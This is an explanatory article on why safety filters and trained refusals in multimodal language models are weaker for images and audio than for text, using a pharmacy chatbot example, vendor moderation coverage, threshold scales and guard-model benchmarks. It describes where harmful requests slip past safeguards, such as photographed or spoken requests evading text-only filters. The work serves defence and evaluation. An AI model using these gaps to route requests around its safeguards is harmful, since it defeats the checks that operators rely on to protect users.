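# Uneven safety filters across text, image and audio inputs in multimodal language models

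## How a multimodal model reads text, images and sound, and where safety checks sit

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images, audio or video as well as text. A user can type a question, photograph a page containing it, or say it aloud. Each kind of input is an input channel, or "modality". Companies that build these models add safeguards against harmful requests, but these are stronger on some channels than on others. In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models requests from eight categories of misuse, once as text alone and once as text with a picture that kept the same intent. With the picture, the share of unsafe requests refused fell by an average of 31.61 percentage points in four open models, by 26.02 points in OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and by 22.12 points in Google's Gemini-3-Flash.

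A pharmacy's chatbot, for example, may discuss prices, stock and opening hours, but must refer dosage questions to the pharmacist. A customer who wants to know how much cough syrup a six-year-old can take could type the question, photograph a handwritten note of it, or ask aloud, and the pharmacy wants the same polite refusal each time. It has two protections, a filter that checks messages and training that taught the model itself to decline dosage questions.

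### From the question to the answer

Typed text takes the simplest path. A tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a table maps each token to a vector (a long list of numbers). The backbone, a large language model usually trained on text first, then processes those vectors. Qwen3.5-Omni, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens (Qwen Team, *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2026).

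Photographs have no such vocabulary. An encoder, a separate network that has already learned from many images, turns the picture into a sequence of vectors. A connector, often a single linear layer or a very small network, then maps them into the space that the backbone reads. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, write the whole model as a composition of these parts, which in words comes to:

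answer = backbone( connector( encoder( image ) ), text tokens )

The handwriting on the customer's note reaches the backbone as a pattern in the image vectors, and the backbone may or may not recognize that pattern as "cough syrup". No step in this chain has to transcribe the note into text.

The model processes sound in a similar way. Qwen3.5-Omni resamples the recording to 16,000 measurements a second and converts it into a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each band of frequencies is over time. Its audio encoder then produces one vector for about every 160 milliseconds, so a four-second question becomes about 25 vectors. These encoders are small compared with the backbone. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) lists 650 million parameters for the previous model's audio encoder, 540 million for its image encoder and 30 billion for its backbone.

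The backbone takes all these vectors in one sequence and generates its answer token by token. In both Qwen models, a part called the Thinker writes the answer as text, and another called the Talker turns it into speech.

A few recent models drop the encoders. Google's Gemma-4 12B passes small squares of pixels and 40-millisecond slices of sound through one linear step into the backbone. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) gave this model the same recordings with different text and images. The internal representation of the sound hardly changed through the first 12 of the model's 48 layers. When they ran text, image and sound separately through the early layers and merged them afterwards, the model answered questions about the three together just as accurately. The early layers therefore seem to act as an encoder, so the outline of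 encoder, connector and backbone still describes such a model fairly well.

### Transcribing first, or listening directly

Voice systems come in two main designs. In a transcribe-first system, a speech recognition program transcribes what the customer said, a language model answers the transcript, and a third program reads the answer aloud. In a direct system, the audio vectors go to the backbone, so no transcript is needed. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, describes both and recommends the first to developers who want each stage to be visible, for instance to run policy checks on the text before the agent responds. It also describes a mixed design, GPT-Live, in which one model handles the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API*, that model can hand reasoning over to a text model such as GPT-6 Astra.

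If the shop's bot transcribes first, the backbone receives the spoken question as typed text, perhaps with a misheard word, and every safeguard on typed input also covers it. The transcript drops tone and emphasis, but these matter little in a question about cough syrup. If the bot listens directly, the backbone receives input that looks nothing like typed text.

A speech model that takes audio directly may still form a transcript internally, a few layers in. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared direct speech models with transcribe-first systems built on the same backbone. One direct model, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its transcribe-first counterpart. On sorting news stories by topic, their agreement was 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and when both were wrong they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Another direct model, Qwen2-Audio,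 diverged much more from its counterpart. Billa also found that the literal transcript emerged inside the direct models and that they needed this text-like information to do their tasks. If a model does build an internal transcript, refusals it learned on text would probably carry over to speech. This is still a guess, because Billa tested tasks like topic and sentiment classification but not refusals.

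Evidence conflicts on which design handles noise better. In Billa's tests, the transcribe-first systems did. Gemini 2.0 Flash, processing the audio directly, was 2.0 points ahead at judging sentiment in clean audio but 5.6 points behind when background chatter was as loud as the speaker. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) reports the reverse for spoken questions in Korean, where the direct model did better at every noise level, though only one direct model was tested. The two designs also make different kinds of mistake. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives a case in which a direct model correctly identified the type of request but replaced the speaker's "rap" with "rock". This is the more serious kind of mistake in a shop that sells many medicines with similar names.

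### The two kinds of safeguard

An external filter is a separate classifier that checks inputs before they reach the model, or outputs before they reach the user. (Other names for it are guard model and moderation model.) Trained refusal is the model's own learned tendency to decline harmful requests. The customer's question meets them in this order:

| Point on the path | Typed | Photographed note | Voice |
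|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before the model | Gets the words themselves | Gets the words only if a program first reads the handwriting | Gets the words only through a transcript |
| Conversion into vectors | Tokenizer and table | Image encoder and connector | Transcript and tokenizer, or audio encoder and connector |
| Trained refusal in the backbone | Works on the kind of input that most safety training used | Works on vectors that little safety training covered | As for typing if the system transcribes, otherwise as for the photograph |
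| Filter after the model | Checks the text of the answer | Checks the text of the answer | Checks the text of the answer, if it runs before the speech |

The first row is where developers are most likely to overestimate their protection. A text filter that catches every typed dosage question will miss one in a photograph of a handwritten note, and an image filter that looks for violence or nudity won't flag the note either. What vendors' filters cover differs from category to category. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a model that used one neural network for text, images and sound and took audio directly, but OpenAI ran its existing moderation model over a transcript of the audio input and output. The filter and the model therefore worked from different versions of the same request, so a word that was transcribed wrongly could pass the filter and still reach the model intact.

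Filters that work on sound itself are recent. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) found no existing model for detecting harmful audio input, so it compared its own classifier with filters that work on transcripts. Unusually, its classifier takes its input from the 21st layer of a speech model, so it checks the request after the model has begun to process it. By early 2026, *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) covered text, images, video and audio with one filter, with average scores of 86.39% on detecting harmful prompts and 72.85% on detecting harmful responses.

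The input paths come together again after the model, and a dosage looks the same in the answer however the customer asked for it. Qwen3-Omni is designed so that its Talker does not depend on the Thinker's internal text representations, which lets a safety filter intervene on the written answer before anyone hears it. But an output filter that checks the answer without the question cannot tell whether "Two spoonfuls, three times a day" is about cough syrup or plant food.

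In a later stage of training, developers teach the backbone to refuse by showing it unsafe requests and rewarding it for declining them. They do this mostly with text, for a practical reason. D'Incà and colleagues note that unsafe multimodal examples are substantially harder to collect, so multimodal models typically inherit their safety from the backbone and get little safety training of their own. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the work involved. To build this test set, the researchers turned 972 written requests into 24 versions each, using various combinations of images, video and speech. Only 80.6% of the generated images and 73.5% of the generated videos passed the first check for whether they kept the original meaning. When the same researchers looked for safety training sets to try, they found two with only text, two that paired text with images, and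 none with audio or video.

Developers are therefore betting that refusals learned on text will carry over. Sometimes the bet pays. OpenAI scored GPT-4o's answers as not unsafe in 95% of text tests and 93% of audio tests, which is nearly level. It made the test audio with a speech synthesizer, however, and reported anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and poor recordings weakened the model's safety. With pictures the bet often fails, as the drop that Zhang and colleagues measured makes plain. (Refusal sets in past a certain point along a direction in the model's internal space, and on their account a request with a picture tends to land short of it.)

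Operators who release a model's weights have a further reason to care about trained refusal, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without its external filters, leaving trained refusal as the only safeguard.

### Three things that are easy to confuse

The modality gap is the separation between text inputs and other inputs in a model's internal space, where they lie in different regions even when they mean the same thing. Researchers can measure it without reading the model's answers. D'Incà and colleagues found that the vectors of all images shared a component that hid the difference between safe and unsafe ones. They estimated this component from randomly coloured pictures with no content, and when they subtracted it, the vectors of safe and unsafe images separated.

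A safety gap between channels means that a model treats the same request differently depending on how it arrives. For example, the shop's bot might refer a customer who types to the pharmacist but give a customer who sends a photograph an amount in millilitres. A missing filter on photographs could cause this even if the model's internal vectors for text and images matched perfectly. Differences between the vectors also don't determine whether the model becomes more likely to answer or to refuse. Zhang and colleagues found that the vectors for unsafe requests with pictures fell on the side where the model answers, whereas D'Incà and colleagues found that those for safe images leaned towards refusal in Google's Gemma3.

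Joint harm comes from the combined meaning of the inputs. Suppose the customer types "How many of these can my daughter have in a day?" and attaches a photograph. If it shows apples, the bot may answer. If it shows a packet of painkillers, the customer is asking for a dosage, although the text mentions no medicine and the photograph contains no question. Even a perfect text filter and a perfect image filter would let this through if each checked only its own input. Adding a filter to the weaker channel closes a simple safety gap, but to catch joint harm, some part of the system has to read the text and image together.

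The picture versions that Zhang and colleagues used combine text with an image, so part of the drop in refusals may come from models failing to connect the two rather than from weaker safety checks. To check for lost meaning, the researchers used two models as judges, which rated 97% and 98% of the unsafe pairs as having the same intent. Of the answers that models gave instead of refusing, between 83.05% and 97.67% engaged at least partly with the unsafe request, so most of the failures were not misunderstandings.

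### The basic measures

Suppose the shop tests its filter on 100 typed dosage questions and 100 ordinary ones. The filter flags 90 of the dosage questions and 5 of the ordinary ones, so its recall (the share of forbidden items it catches) is 90% and its false positive rate (the share of harmless items it wrongly flags) is 5%.

That 5% false positive rate can make most flags wrong when few messages ask for a dosage. If 20 out of 1,000 messages do, the filter catches 18 of them and also flags 49 of the 980 harmless messages. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is then only about 27%. A published recall figure means little without a precision or false positive rate.

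Similar counts apply to the model itself. The refusal rate is the share of requests it declines. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, such as a question about whether the shop stocks cough syrup. Testers need both numbers, because a bot that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate on dosage questions. When D'Incà and colleagues pushed Gemma3 towards refusal at one badly chosen layer, for example, it declined 96.4% of safe queries. They counted refusals by matching stock phrases such as "I am sorry". This common method would miss a refusal worded as "our pharmacist can help you with that".

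Safety is harder to measure with images and sound because a model may fail to answer only because it could not make out the question. If a model can read 70 of 100 photographed notes, and it refuses 35 of those and gives a dosage for 14, its harmful rate is 14% over all the notes but 20% over the notes it understood. The 20% rate is the one that will hold when cameras improve. Pan and colleagues first ask the model a separate, harmless question about what it perceives, then score safety only on the inputs it describes correctly.

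Finally, the miss rates of the two safeguards multiply, so weaknesses in both compound. Suppose the filter catches 90% of typed dosage questions and the model declines 80% of the rest. Then 2 in 100 get an answer. If the filter catches only 40% of photographed notes and the model declines half of the rest, 30 in 100 get an answer, which is fifteen times as many.

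## Moderation filters: what each one covers in text, images and audio

The pharmacy's filter in that calculation caught 90% of typed dosage questions but only 40% of photographed ones. Commercial filters have similar gaps, for three reasons. Some don't check images for certain harms at all. Others use a threshold that is in effect stricter for one type of input than another. Some are also less accurate on images or sound. Vendors document their categories and most of their settings, but publish much less about accuracy, especially for images.

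### Which harms each filter looks for

OpenAI's moderation model, omni-moderation, gives each input a score between 0 and 1 in 13 categories. The score is the model's confidence that the input contains that kind of content. In its moderation guide, as it stood in November 2026, OpenAI marks seven of the categories as text only:

| Categories | Text | Image sent without text |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment; threatening harassment | Scored | Always 0 |
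| Hate; threatening hate | Scored | Always 0 |
| Illicit advice; violent illicit advice | Scored | Always 0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | Scored | Always 0 (a separate classifier exists) |
| Self-harm; intent to self-harm; self-harm instructions | Scored | Scored |
| Sexual content | Scored | Scored |
| Violence; graphic violence | Scored | Scored |

In the text-only rows, 0 means "not assessed", although in a log it looks the same as the score of a harmless picture. A developer who counts how many uploaded images scored above 0.5 for hate will find none, whatever people uploaded. The response includes a field listing the input types that each score applies to, so applications can read it to tell an unchecked image from a clean one.

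The most important text-only category is probably illicit advice, which covers instructions for committing illegal acts, because many of the requests a chatbot ought to refuse fall under it. If an application extracts the words from a picture and submits them as text, all 13 categories apply to those words.

The row on minors needs a qualification, because OpenAI offers approved organizations a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse. It tells developers not to send suspected material to omni-moderation. To use the separate classifier, developers at approved organizations have to add another request, because it doesn't work with the option that returns moderation scores together with a generated answer.

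None of the 13 categories in OpenAI's *omni-moderation* model covers sound. The developer documentation lists audio and video as not supported, so a spoken request can reach this filter only as a transcript.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a filter service called Bedrock Guardrails. According to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*, the text filter is on by default, but developers have to switch on the image filter. The categories that the image filter covers depend on the data centre's region. In Northern Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt and Tokyo, it covers hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct (seeking or giving information about crime or fraud) and prompt attacks (attempts to get around the model's safeguards). In eight other regions, including Ireland, the image filter is still in preview and covers only the first four categories.

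AWS's sample code applies four filter categories to both text and images but checks for misconduct and prompt attacks in text alone, so a developer in Frankfurt who copies it leaves out two image checks that the region supports. The AWS service accepts JPEG and PNG images of up to 4 megabytes, whereas OpenAI accepts up to 20. AWS also evaluates only the first 100 words of any text in an image, which would cover the customer's handwritten note but not the whole leaflet from a packet of medicine.

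Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety is more even, with the same four harm categories for text and images: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A short list is easier to apply evenly, but a question about how to commit fraud fits none of the four categories, whether it is sent as text or as an image.

Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in April 2025, is a guard model that developers can download and run themselves. Its model card, *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, lists 14 hazard categories, and only one of them, the abuse of code-running tools, is limited to text. On paper this is close to full coverage of images, but Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* adds conditions. The model judges an image together with its accompanying text, which should be in English, and isn't designed to classify an image alone. It also doesn't support AI-generated images.

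*Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound, tests newer guard models that accept different types of input. Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard read only text, even in tasks that include a picture or a video. Nemotron 3.5, SingGuard and Shieldstral read text and images, and for tasks that paired text with a video, the testers gave them only the text. A guard still returns a verdict when it hasn't received the whole request, and a verdict of "safe" doesn't show the operator that part was missing.

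In the pharmacy example, a question about cough syrup for a six-year-old matches none of the content categories that OpenAI, AWS or Microsoft list. Llama Guard 4 has a closer category, which covers specialized medical, legal and financial advice. A guard that takes a written policy fits better. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the chip company NVIDIA that accepts free-text rules along with the message and one image. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) turns moderation into a yes-or-no question, which also lets an operator change the policy. The pharmacy could write its dosage rule once and apply it to both typed and photographed questions, though the model might still follow it less reliably on photographs.

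### Why the same setting can be stricter on one channel

Most filters produce a score or a severity level, and the operator picks the threshold at which to block. In AWS's product, if a developer selects both text and images for a category, the same filter strength (none, low, medium or high) applies to both.

According to Microsoft's documentation, Azure AI Content Safety rates text on a severity scale from 0 to 7, but its image model returns only 0, 2, 4 or 6. Microsoft also offers a shortened scale for text that rounds odd ratings down, so 3 becomes 2 and 5 becomes 4. If the image model's levels correspond to the same rounding, a developer who blocks everything rated 3 or higher on the full scale will block text of severity 3 but allow an image of severity 3, because the image is rated 2 and the threshold for images is effectively 4.

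The definitions of the levels also differ between text and images. Microsoft's Foundry platform, where developers deploy models, grades both as safe, low, medium or high. The technical specifications of a gun are safe as text, while a picture of a gun on display is low. Text about hunting is safe, but a picture of a hunted animal's body is medium. This difference may well be sensible, since a photograph can disturb people in a way that a description doesn't, but a threshold of "low" blocks the picture of the gun and lets the specifications through.

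Microsoft's text definitions cover what a writer asks for, such as advice on carrying out a violent act, while its image definitions mostly describe what a picture shows. A photo of a written request shows a sheet of paper, so it isn't obvious which image severity level applies. Azure AI Content Safety has a third model for images with text, which uses the full severity scale from 0 to 7.

The same setting name can mean opposite things on Foundry and AWS. On Foundry, a threshold of "low" flags everything from low severity upwards, and "high" flags only the most severe content. Microsoft's table describes this behaviour but reverses the labels, calling "low" the least restrictive setting and "high" the most restrictive. On AWS, "high" blocks the most. A team that moves from AWS to Foundry and keeps its settings on "high" would go from the strictest filtering to the loosest.

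Comparing scores between 0 and 1 also has a problem, though a subtler one. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of harm, so that about 70% of the items scored 0.7 are harmful. Suppose the pharmacy has a perfectly calibrated filter and receives 1,000 typed messages and 1,000 photographs, with 20 dosage questions in each batch. Typed words are clear, so the filter gives 20 messages a score of 0.9, and 18 of those are dosage questions. The other 980 messages get 0.002. Handwriting is harder to read, so the highest score for any photograph is 0.4. The filter gives that score to 40 photographs, 16 of which are dosage questions, and the other 960 get 0.004.

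| Threshold | Typed questions caught | Harmless messages blocked | Photographed questions caught | Harmless photographs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on both channels | 18 of 20 | 2 of 980 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 |
| 0.5 on text, 0.3 on photographs | 18 of 20 | 2 of 980 | 16 of 20 | 24 of 980 |

If the filter uses the same threshold for typed and photographed questions, it catches 90% of the typed ones and none of the photographed ones, even though every score is right. Lowering the threshold for photographs restores most of the protection but increases the number of harmless items blocked from 2 to 26.

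An operator still has a reason to keep the thresholds equal. A photograph that scores 0.4 is more likely harmless than not, and a customer with a legitimate photograph could reasonably object to a lower bar for blocking it. With calibrated scores, equal thresholds require the same certainty on every channel before the operator blocks anything. They don't give equal recall or equal false positive rates, and when the filter is less accurate on one channel, the operator generally can't equalize thresholds, recall and false positive rates all at once. If a missed dosage question could hurt a child and a wrongly blocked photograph only sends someone to the pharmacist, the lower threshold is the better choice.

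Real scores aren't perfectly calibrated, so in practice the operator tests the filter on labelled examples from each channel. It then picks the threshold that gives the desired recall, or the highest false positive rate it will accept. This takes a fair amount of data, because with 100 harmful photographs and a measured recall of 80%, the true recall could easily be 8 points higher or lower.

*PGuard* (2026), a guard from Alibaba, reads the internal representations of the model it protects. Its developers calibrated separate thresholds for text and for images with text, and also for requests and for answers. Operators can also set a threshold for each category. A threshold has to be rechecked when the model that produces the scores changes. OpenAI warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration because it plans to keep upgrading the model behind them. Those upgrades have been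 slow, and a copy of the model's documentation from May 2026 listed only one version, from September 2024.

### How accurate the filters are

A better threshold can't make up for a filter that confuses harmful and harmless images. Testers compare filters using measures that account for both missed harmful images and wrongly flagged harmless ones. The most common is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high.

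OpenAI's published figures for its filter cover only text. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each of 13 categories, from tests run at the model's release in September 2024. This measure summarizes precision across all thresholds. A perfect filter scores 1, and one that guesses scores roughly the share of harmful items in the test. Results differ widely even within text. Sexual content has the highest score, 0.950, while instructions for self-harm score 0.673 and threatening harassment 0.637. The six categories that also apply to images have no published image scores, so developers have to test how well the filter works on photographs themselves.

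Meta does break down the results for Llama Guard 4. The first, third and last columns of numbers below are from Meta's card, and the others are simple arithmetic from them:

| Test set | Recall | Missed per 1,000 harmful | False positive rate | Wrongly flagged per 1,000 harmless | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 310 | 11% | 110 | 61% |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 570 | 3% | 30 | 51% |
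| One image | 41% | 590 | 9% | 90 | 38% |
| Several images | 61% | 390 | 9% | 90 | 52% |

With one image in the conversation, the filter misses nearly twice as many harmful items as in English text. Meta used its own test set, and the results are for output filtering, in which the guard judges the chatbot's answer. The harmful item is therefore always an answer, and the image is only part of the conversation before it. The items also differ from row to row, so the gap might come from the images, or the answers in the image set might just be harder to judge. If the filter simply failed to read images, it would also be hard to explain why it does better with several images than with one.

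In the row for other languages, recall is almost as low as for one image, but the false positive rate is only 3%. A lower threshold could probably raise recall there without flagging too many harmless items. With one image, the filter already flags 9% of harmless items and still misses 59% of harmful ones, which suggests that it is inaccurate and not just that its threshold is too high.

One possible cause is the training data, in which Meta used about three text-only examples for every example containing images. An experiment with another guard gives some reason to doubt that this ratio explains much. *OMNIGUARD* is a family of guard models that write out their reasoning, separate from the audio classifier of the same name described earlier. Its developers left one channel at a time out of the training data. On images, F1 was 78.3% for versions trained on images and 76.8% for the version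 that was not. Removing text also hurt the results on synthetic speech. If safety judgments carry over between channels this well, a large share of text may help with images too. But OMNIGUARD started from a model that already handled all four channels, and nobody has published the same experiment for Llama Guard 4.

Outside tests agree surprisingly closely with Meta's figures. *GuardReasoner-Omni* tested Llama Guard 4 on harmful requests and reported an F1 of 62.77% on text and 38.76% on images. However, three of its five image test sets contain images without text, which Meta excludes from the intended use. Singh and colleagues also note that some well-known test sets rely heavily on synthetic images, which Llama Guard 4 doesn't support either. These scores therefore reflect unsupported use and are a poor guide to how the model performs when used as intended.

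Llama Guard 3 Vision, a previous-generation guard for conversations about images, is an extreme example. *OMNIGUARD* tested it on three sets of images without text, and it labelled every image safe. Its F1 was 0. Its average accuracy was still 64.2% because most of the images were harmless, so accuracy alone would be misleading.

Newer guards have narrowed the gap. The scores below are F1 in percent, for harmful requests or harmful content in the input:

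| Guard | Text | Images, with or without text | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, as tested by *GuardReasoner-Omni* | 62.8 | 38.8 | Doesn't accept it |
| *PGuard*, on the Qwen3.5-9B model | 83.6 | 74.1 | Not covered |
| Nemotron 3.5 (Singh and colleagues) | 85 | 81 | Doesn't accept it |
| *OMNIGUARD*, larger version | 77.2 | 74.9 | 65.8 |
| *GuardReasoner-Omni*, larger version | 82.0 | 92.4 | 86.0 |

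The rows come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the guards, and even within a row the text and image items don't have matching content. The results do show that a gap of more than 20 points between text and images is no longer typical. PGuard still scores 9.5 points lower on images than on text despite its separately calibrated thresholds, so calibration alone didn't remove its gap.

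GuardReasoner-Omni does better on images than on text, probably in part because of its training data. Four of its five image test sets come from collections that also supplied training examples, compared with three of its nine text test sets. Models usually do better on material that resembles their training data, and customers' photographs of handwritten notes may not resemble it at all.

Filters also flag some harmless images. Singh and colleagues ran Nemotron 3.5 on ordinary exam questions, diagrams and documents, and it wrongly flagged about 3% of them, compared with 2.6% for Llama Guard 4. Most of the false positives were documents. The researchers suggest that forms and scanned pages can look like private information. A pharmacy whose customers regularly send photographs of prescriptions could therefore have a false positive rate well above 3%.

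### Filters that listen

Audio has the fewest filters and the least trustworthy scores. GuardReasoner-Omni averages 86% on audio, but its results vary widely between benchmarks. The larger version scores 100% on spoken versions of AdvBench, a well-known list of harmful requests, but 45.4% on MuTox, a collection of real speech that people labelled for toxic language. Similarly, *OMNIGUARD* scores 87.8% on written requests that its developers converted to speech, but 43.7% on the English part of MuTox.

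These guards may fail on real voices, but the real and synthetic speech tests also differ in content. MuTox covers insults and abuse, where people disagree on what counts, while the synthetic sets mostly contain dangerous requests. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a filter that flags everything gets a perfect F1. A fair comparison would have actors read the same harmful and harmless requests that the synthesizer speaks.

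A text filter with a transcript could also do much of what these guards do with synthetic speech. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) collected the rules of more than 20 podcast, conferencing, messaging and streaming services and looked for violations that a transcript doesn't contain. A transcript leaves out screams and the sound of someone handling a weapon, and it doesn't show that the speaker is a child or that the voice is an imitation of a politician. On this basis they built a test set of over 10,000 recordings in 17 languages, including harmless ones with misleading sounds, such as a siren in a film.

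The guard from Kang and colleagues has two parts. One analyses the sound for dangerous noises and for the speaker's identity and age. The other transcribes the speech and runs a text filter on the transcript. They report accuracy 15% higher than Gemini 3 acting as the judge, in roughly half the time. However, the only harmful recordings they kept were ones that ordinary transcript filters had failed to flag. This is a good way to find out what such filters miss, but it doesn't measure how often they miss harmful audio in normal use. For the pharmacy, where the danger lies in the words "how much" and "six-year-old", a good transcript filter would provide most of the protection.

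### Combining separate filters

An operator with a text filter and an image filter has to decide what happens when they disagree. The usual rule is to block a message if either one flags it. This raises recall, but it also adds up the false alarms. If the false positive rates are a and b, and the two filters make their mistakes independently, then:

combined false positive rate = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

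If two separate filters had Llama Guard 4's false positive rates for English text and single images, 11% and 9%, the text filter would flag 110 of 1,000 harmless messages with a photograph and the image filter would flag 90. If their errors were independent, both would flag about 10 of the same messages, so a system using both filters would block about 190, or 19%.

The two filters may not err independently, so the true figure could be anywhere from 11% to 20%. It would be 11% if the text filter also wrongly flagged every message that the image filter wrongly flags, and 20% if they never wrongly flagged the same message. In a pharmacy, some overlap is likely because a question about strong painkillers and a photograph of the packet could set off both filters for the same reason.

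The same formula applies to recall, but only if both filters can detect the harm. If the text filter's recall on a forbidden request is 69% and the image filter's is 41%, together they catch 1 − 0.31 × 0.59, or about 82%. But suppose the dosage question is in the photograph and the customer has typed only "Can you help me with this?" The text filter then receives a harmless sentence, which it flags at its usual false-alarm rate of about 11%. Combined recall falls to 1 − 0.89 × 0.59, or about 47%, and the 6 points gained over the image filter alone come from those false alarms. The text filter still adds all its false alarms on harmless requests, but almost no protection. An operator that wants to protect photographs should improve the image filter, or extract the words from the picture, before adding more checks on typed text.

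The opposite rule blocks a message only if both filters flag it. With the same numbers and the same assumption, the false positive rate falls to about 1%, but recall falls to 28% even when both filters can detect the harm. A cascade is a sensible version of this rule. A fast filter checks everything and passes only the suspicious items to a slower, more careful one. PGuard offers this arrangement, with an external guard that reasons about the flagged content. If the first filter catches 41% of harmful photographs, the system can't catch more than 41% of them, however good the reviewer is. The first filter's threshold on the weaker channel should therefore be low enough to send most doubtful cases to the reviewer.

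Operators can also filter both requests and answers. Meta reports that in some internal tests, checking requests reduced violations more than checking answers did, but also led to more refusals. A filter on the answer gives the chatbot a chance to respond safely to a bad request. It is especially helpful when input filters are uneven across text, images and audio, because the answer is text whatever the input, although Meta's figures for conversations with one image show that it is not guaranteed to help. How much an output filter can prevent also depends on whether it finishes before the answer reaches the customer.

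The right rule can depend on the service as well as the channel. In Kang and colleagues' guard, a third component uses the scores for sound and words to select an action for each setting. The speaker's identity matters most in a voice-cloning service, while the words usually matter more in a voice chat. Some of their rules cover combinations, such as a public figure's voice with false information. A rule that blocks when either score is high would miss these cases, because each score can be acceptable by itself.

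## Harm that appears only when inputs are read together

Suppose a customer sends a photo of a packet of painkillers and asks, "How many of these can my daughter have in a day?" Separate text and image filters would each be right to pass their own input, but they would miss any risk that comes from the combination. Systems also make the opposite mistake and block a harmless message because one part of it looks alarming.

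### What two separate verdicts can't settle

In this table, "unsafe" means that the input asks the pharmacy's chatbot for a dosage. Every verdict on a single input is correct.

| Typed text | Photograph | Text alone | Photograph alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How many of these can my daughter have?" | Apples | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| "How many of these can my daughter have?" | Painkillers | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
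| "Translate this so I can show the pharmacist" | Note asking for a dose | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| "Please answer this" | Note asking for a dose | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| "How many spoonfuls for a six-year-old?" | Tin of cocoa | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| "How many spoonfuls for a six-year-old?" | Cough syrup | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| "How many spoonfuls for a six-year-old?" | School worksheet with a sum about doses | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
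| "How many spoonfuls for a six-year-old?" | Note asking for a dose | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The eight rows form four pairs, and the two rows in each pair have the same filter verdicts but opposite correct answers. Any rule based only on the verdicts must treat both rows of a pair alike, so it gets exactly four of the eight rows right. Blocking a message when either filter flags it catches three of the four dosage questions, but misses the one with the painkillers and blocks three harmless messages. Catching that question too would require blocking messages that neither filter flags, which are nearly all the messages the shop receives.

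More informative filters would help here, but greater accuracy wouldn't, because these verdicts are already right. Suppose one filter scores how likely the photograph is to show medicine, and the other scores how likely the text is to ask about an amount. The painkiller message scores high on both and the apple message scores high on only one, so adding the scores separates them.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, paired safe and hazardous scenes with requests to describe the scene or to act on it. For example, describing a spoiled dish is harmless, but serving it is not. Only one of the four combinations in each group is unsafe, so a rule that reads only one input can rank it first in at most half of the groups. Simple classifiers trained on the internal states of two open models ranked it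 first in 95.8% and 93.0% of groups. When the researchers encoded the text and image separately and gave the classifier both encodings, the figures were 93.0% and 85.9%. A classifier can therefore detect most of this joint harm without the two inputs interacting inside the model, provided it receives the encodings themselves and not just a "safe" or "unsafe" label for each input.

Adding scores fails when the same text is dangerous with one picture and safe with another, and a second text has the reverse pattern. Suppose a driver types "I'll keep left" or "I'll keep right" and attaches a photograph of a British or a French road. The system should warn the driver if text score + image score exceeds a threshold *t*. The two safe messages require:

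left + British ≤ *t*, and right + French ≤ *t*

The two dangerous ones require:

right + British > *t*, and left + French > *t*

The first pair of conditions requires the four scores to sum to at most 2*t*, and the second requires them to sum to more than 2*t*, so no choice of scores satisfies both pairs. A filter therefore has to assess the words and the road together.

A good benchmark score doesn't prove that a model reads the inputs together. The same researchers audited five public test sets for safety judgments that depend on context, and found that in each one the image alone could help predict the label. In MMSafeAware, a classifier that saw only colour statistics separated safe from unsafe items perfectly. When the researchers paired harmless and harmful requests with identical photographs, the text predicted the label instead. A classifier that saw a blank grey image in place of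 the photograph ranked a random harmful item above a random harmless one about 96% of the time.

Many tests that use images and text don't involve harm that depends on combining the two. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classes FigStep, a set of harmful instructions written inside pictures, as safe text with an unsafe image. A filter that read the picture correctly could catch those requests from the image alone. SIUO, which the same paper uses for cases where two safe inputs are harmful together, has only 167 pairs.

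### VLSU: reading each part and combining them

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test, built at Apple, with 8,187 pairs of real photographs and English text in 15 harm categories, including self-harm, weapons, fraud and hate speech. Its grades are "safe", "unsafe" and "borderline". Borderline content touches on a harmful subject without promoting harm, such as a history lesson about a massacre. Models should answer borderline messages, but with some care. Judged as a whole, 2,186 pairs are safe, 3,312 are borderline and 2,689 are unsafe.

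The VLSU dataset grades the image, the text and their combination as safe, borderline or unsafe, but only 17 of the 27 possible patterns appear in it. Combinations with clearly unsafe text were always unsafe, and no combination with a borderline or unsafe image was fully safe. In VLSU, the reverse error therefore mostly means treating a borderline combination as unsafe.

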